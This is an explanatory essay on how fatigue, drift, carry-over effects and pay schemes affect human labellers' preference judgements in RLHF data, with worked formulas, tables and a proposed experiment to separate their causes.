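Pairs that split labellers almost evenly make better repeats and anchors because shifts in judgement are easier to see on them. Suppose labellers come to favour one answer by an extra 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If they were evenly split before, that answer's share rises to 60%, which is fairly easy to notice, but if 95% already chose it, its share rises only to 97%. The developer should also swap the sides of the two answers on each repeat, because someone who always clicks "left" would otherwise look perfectly consistent. A repeat that comes too soon mostly tests whether the labeller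 remembers their earlier choice.

If labellers gradually become harsher, shuffling two models' answers together keeps the comparison between them fair, because both models are affected about equally. Shuffling does not protect an absolute figure, such as how often either model beats a human-written answer. It also does not protect the comparison if labellers become less tolerant of long answers and one model writes longer answers than the other.

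*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the labeller, but usually lack records of breaks, workload and earlier content. With timestamps and identifiers, a researcher can roughly reconstruct sessions by treating a long gap as a break. But if tired labellers choose to stop early, the late labels will come from those who still have energy, and the data will understate the effects of fatigue. Randomly assigning labellers to take breaks after either 30 or 60 minutes would give a fairer comparison.

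### Agreement can rise while judgements shift

Many developers monitor inter-annotator agreement, but it can't reveal a shift that all labellers share. Suppose every labeller chooses the longer answer in 50% of pairs in week one and 80% in week six, with each choice independent. Two labellers agree when both choose the longer answer or both choose the shorter one:

week one: 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%

week six: 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

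Agreement has risen by 18 points, which a developer might credit to better training. If the labellers' preference had instead gone from 80% to 20%, agreement would have been 68% both times, even though the preference had reversed.

Removing labellers who disagree with their colleagues would make this worse, because a labeller who kept to the original standard would now be the outlier. To detect the shift, the developer needs to compare the team's current judgements with ones that haven't shifted, such as earlier judgements of the same anchors (as in OpenAI's 2020 check on summaries) or judgements from a group that hasn't been doing the work.

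### Estimating the labeller's effect

Examiners have long faced a similar problem, since a candidate's mark depends partly on who does the marking. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, estimates the quality of each performance, the difficulty of each task and the severity of each rater together. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add effects of the order in which a rater works. Leaving out several terms, their model is:

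ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = a(t) × (θ(current) − b − ρ × θ(previous) − c(k))

Here θ is the quality of an item, b is the rater's severity and c(k) is how hard it is to earn score k rather than the score below. Discrimination, a(t), is how sharply the rater separates good items from bad ones at position t in the sequence. It follows a smooth curve, so it can rise as raters learn and fall as they tire.

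The term ρ measures carry-over from the previous item. When it is positive, a rater is stricter after a good item. For example, if ρ is 0.3, a is 1, and b, c(k) and the current item's quality are all 0, a rater choosing between two neighbouring scores has a 35% chance of giving the higher one after an item with a quality of 2, and a 65% chance after one with a quality of −2. When ρ is negative, a good item raises the next score and a bad item lowers it.

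In this model, a rater's severity changes over time only through the effect of the previous item. The model would need a different term to describe a rater who slowly becomes stricter regardless of what came before. Mignemi and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Uto for that kind of drift.

Researchers applied their model to ratings from 100 people who had each smelled ten odours at home and rated them on scales that included pleasantness and familiarity. Discrimination rose from about 0.86 at the first odour to 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. Some raters had large estimates of carry-over, but the intervals around those estimates included zero, so ten odours per person were too few to show who was affected.

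In this dataset, the order effects also did little to improve the model's predictions. Mignemi and colleagues compared models using WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data, where lower is better. Allowing for interactions between raters, odours and questions reduced WAIC by about 1,500 points, while adding order effects reduced it by another 14.

### From single scores to pairs

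A developer can't apply this model directly to preference labels, because severity cancels out when someone compares two answers. A pairwise version would instead need to track changes in what the labeller values, such as length:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a(t) × [r(A) − r(B) + w(t) × (length of A − length of B)])

Here w(t) is the extra weight the labeller gives to length at position t. If the labeller loses concentration, a(t) falls, and if the labeller loses patience with long answers, w(t) falls. The table shows why the developer needs both pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter to tell these changes apart. In the table, the better answer leads by 1, the answers differ in length by one unit, and either a falls from 1 to 0.4 or w falls from 0 to −0.6.

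| Labeller's state | Chooses the better answer when it is longer | Chooses the better answer when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 73% | 73% |
| Less discriminating | 60% | 60% |
| Less patient with length | 60% | 83% |

To include carry-over, w could also depend on the length of the answers the labeller had just read. Other features, such as warmth or layout, would need their own weights.

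The quality terms would also have to change. In the odour study, an average of about 17 people rated each odour, enough to estimate a separate quality for each. Most model answers appear in only one or two comparisons, so the developer would have to estimate r from the text with a reward model, trained together with the labeller's terms. The developer could then score answers with a(t) and w(t) fixed at their early-session values, if it wants those judgements.

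Mignemi and colleagues use one discrimination curve for all raters, because estimating a separate curve for each rater would require many more items. Their curve is smooth, so it would also blur a sudden change, such as one caused by a new guideline.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer model of labellers' errors could account for some inconsistencies, but object that it would treat them all as differing only in degree. A person who prefers A under some wordings and B under others has given the developer some information, but a better estimate of noise cannot extract any from a person who has no opinion about either answer.

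### Monitoring and paying labellers

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how many checks a company needs to tell whether a labeller is working carefully, and how it should pay labellers to encourage care. Like the users in Cai and Li's model, the labellers in theirs judge carefully with probability η and otherwise choose at random.

The usual check on a labeller is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. This works poorly when preferences are close, because even careful labellers often disagree with the expert. Even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per person on three of four public datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences are clear. Liu and colleagues remark that a company able to pay experts to check a few hundred of each labeller's 1,000 weekly labels could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

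They propose hidden repeats instead. The chance that someone gives the same answer twice is:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

The term δ allows for careful people who change their minds. It ranges from 0, where they never do, to 1, where their second answer matches their first only as often as a coin toss would. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small and set it at 0.02 in their simulations of pay. But in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all fully careful, δ would be 0.64.

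The next table shows how much this matters. It gives the number of checks needed to tell a fully careful labeller from one who is careful 80% of the time, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. For the expert check, we assume that 73% of people prefer A in every pair and that the expert is a typical member of this population.

| Check | Match rate, fully careful | Match rate, 80% careful | Checks needed |
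|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges the same pairs | 60.6% | 58.5% | About 3,300 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.02 | 99.0% | 89.2% | About 40 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.64 | 68.0% | 64.4% | About 1,100 |

Repeats are the better check in both cases, but at the higher δ they too become impractical for judging individuals. The true δ is probably lower for repeats within one session than for repeats over three days. The company would still have to estimate δ separately, because it cannot distinguish carelessness from changes of mind using the match rate alone.

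The formula also assumes that careless people choose at random, but a labeller who always picks the longer answer without reading would pass every repeated comparison. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, consistency checks also miss people who misinterpret a criterion but apply their interpretation consistently. For example, someone might always take "helpful" to mean "comforting".

Liu and colleagues then ask how to base pay on the repeats. In their economic model, the labeller chooses η by weighing pay against effort, and the company sees only the results of n checks. They measure how far the company's outcome falls short of an ideal in which it could observe η directly. If the company pays a bonus for passing a threshold, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). It shrinks in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the share of consistent answers, and no other scheme makes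 it shrink faster. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its size with the bonus and 25% with steadily rising pay.

The shortfall comes from luck. A careful labeller can miss a threshold by one unlucky repeat and lose the whole bonus, so labellers who dislike risk want higher pay to accept the deal. Under steady pay, one unlucky repeat lowers their pay very little. If labellers didn't mind risk, the steady scheme would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

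These results come from theory and simulation, and the study did not test either scheme on real labellers. In the model, a labeller can respond to pay only by taking more care. A real labeller could also keep notes, try to spot the repeats, or adopt a simple rule that is easy to apply consistently, such as choosing the longer response. Paying for consistency could then produce stable labels that reflect length more than quality.

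### Response times and other signs of strength

Response times seem an attractive alternative because platforms can record them at no extra cost. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* therefore ranks each labeller's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. Each labeller's times are ranked separately so that a quick reader isn't mistaken for someone with strong opinions.

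In simulations where response times reflected strength of preference, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. It performed poorly on MultiPref's real labels, and the paper concludes that response time was not a useful sign of strength there. This may be because MultiPref's additional questions added to the recorded time. A simpler task might give a clearer signal, but tired and careless labellers would also answer quickly.

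Other measures of preference strength did better. Ranking pairs by how far the four labellers agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using labellers' own ratings of their preferences as clear or slight raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. However, measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, and giving more weight to pairs that all labellers agree on would also give more weight to any shift in judgement they all share.

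### Filtering and reweighting

Dropping inconsistent labellers is the simplest correction, but it can skew the data if people with one preference are less consistent than others. Suppose 70 labellers favour detailed answers and choose them 90% of the time, while 30 favour brief answers and choose them 70% of the time. If they judged the same pairs again, the first group would be expected to repeat 82% of their choices and the second group 58%. Dropping labellers who score below 65% would remove everyone who prefers brevity and raise the share of labels favouring detail from 72% to 90%. The fitted gap between detailed and brief answers would more than double, from 0.94 to 2.20.

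The same cut-off would have been a good decision if those 30 people had been clicking at random. Retest agreement alone wouldn't show whether they were, but the direction of their choices would help, since random clickers have no overall preference for brevity. Filtering on PluriHarms was similarly ambiguous, because the people it removed may have been making finer distinctions about harm.

Reweighting keeps every label but counts some more than others. In the earlier example of fresh and tired labellers, 80% of labels came from tired people and the fitted model favoured the careless answer. Counting each fresh label four times would give the two states equal weight, moving the fitted gap from −0.21 to 0.22 in favour of the careful answer. It would also reduce precision: 2,000 fresh labels and 8,000 tired ones, weighted this way, would be about as precise as 6,400 equally weighted labels.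 The developer also has to know who was tired and have some fresh labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models. Cai and Li's attentiveness filter improved a tuned model, but only with simulated users who all had the same preferences. A fair test with real people would compare a reward model trained on the filtered labels with one trained on a random subset of the same size, and test both on new choices from everyone, including the people the filter removed. If accuracy rose for the people the filter kept but fell for those it removed, the filter would probably have removed people with different preferences.

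### An experiment to separate the causes

The studies of users and paid labellers changed the people, the prompts, the instructions and the form of feedback all at once. A better experiment would hold the prompts and answers fixed. Participants would submit questions they wanted answered, and two models would answer each one. Three groups would then judge the same pairs of answers: the people who wrote the prompts, other users, and paid labellers. Half of each group would receive written guidelines and half would not, which makes six arms.

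The same participants could serve as both authors and other users by judging their own pairs and someone else's in random order. Any difference between those arms could not then come from recruiting different people. Researchers can also assign guidelines at random, although nobody should judge first with them and then without. They cannot randomly assign labelling experience, so comparing experienced labellers with other people would still mix the effect of experience with that of whatever leads people to take the job.

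Each person would see the pairs in a separate random order. Some pairs would reappear later in the session with the sides swapped, and again a week later. In the main comparison, everyone would judge the same small number of pairs, so that the labellers' usual workload didn't distort the results. Another group of labellers would work long sessions with randomly timed breaks, to test whether their choices move away from those of people who judge only a few pairs.

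Small shifts take many judgements to detect. Suppose 50% of choices in one arm favour the answer that agrees with the user, and the true figure in another arm is 55%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 1,570 independent judgements per arm. Judgements from one session are not independent, so the design effect raises the number:

| Judgements per session | Design effect if ρ = 0.05 | Judgements needed per arm |
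|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2,280 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 9,340 |

With sessions of ten, six arms would need about 13,700 judgements, not counting repeats. The value of ρ used here is only a guess, so a pilot would have to estimate it. Using the same pairs in every arm should reduce the number of judgements somewhat, because differences between pairs partly cancel. But each arm would need about twice as many judgements to test whether guidelines change labellers' choices by five points more than they change users' choices.

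The researchers would then train one reward model per arm, starting from the same language model and using the same number of labels, and test each on new choices from every group. This stage would probably need far more labels than the comparison of choices, since OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers should also train each model several times, because results vary with the random starting point. *ResponseRank*, for example, averaged over 30 runs.

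The repeated judgements would show how much each group's inconsistency limits these scores. If the model trained on labellers' choices predicted authors' choices as well as the model trained on the authors' own choices, a developer could buy labels with little loss. If it did worse only when the labellers had followed guidelines, the developer should check the guidelines first.
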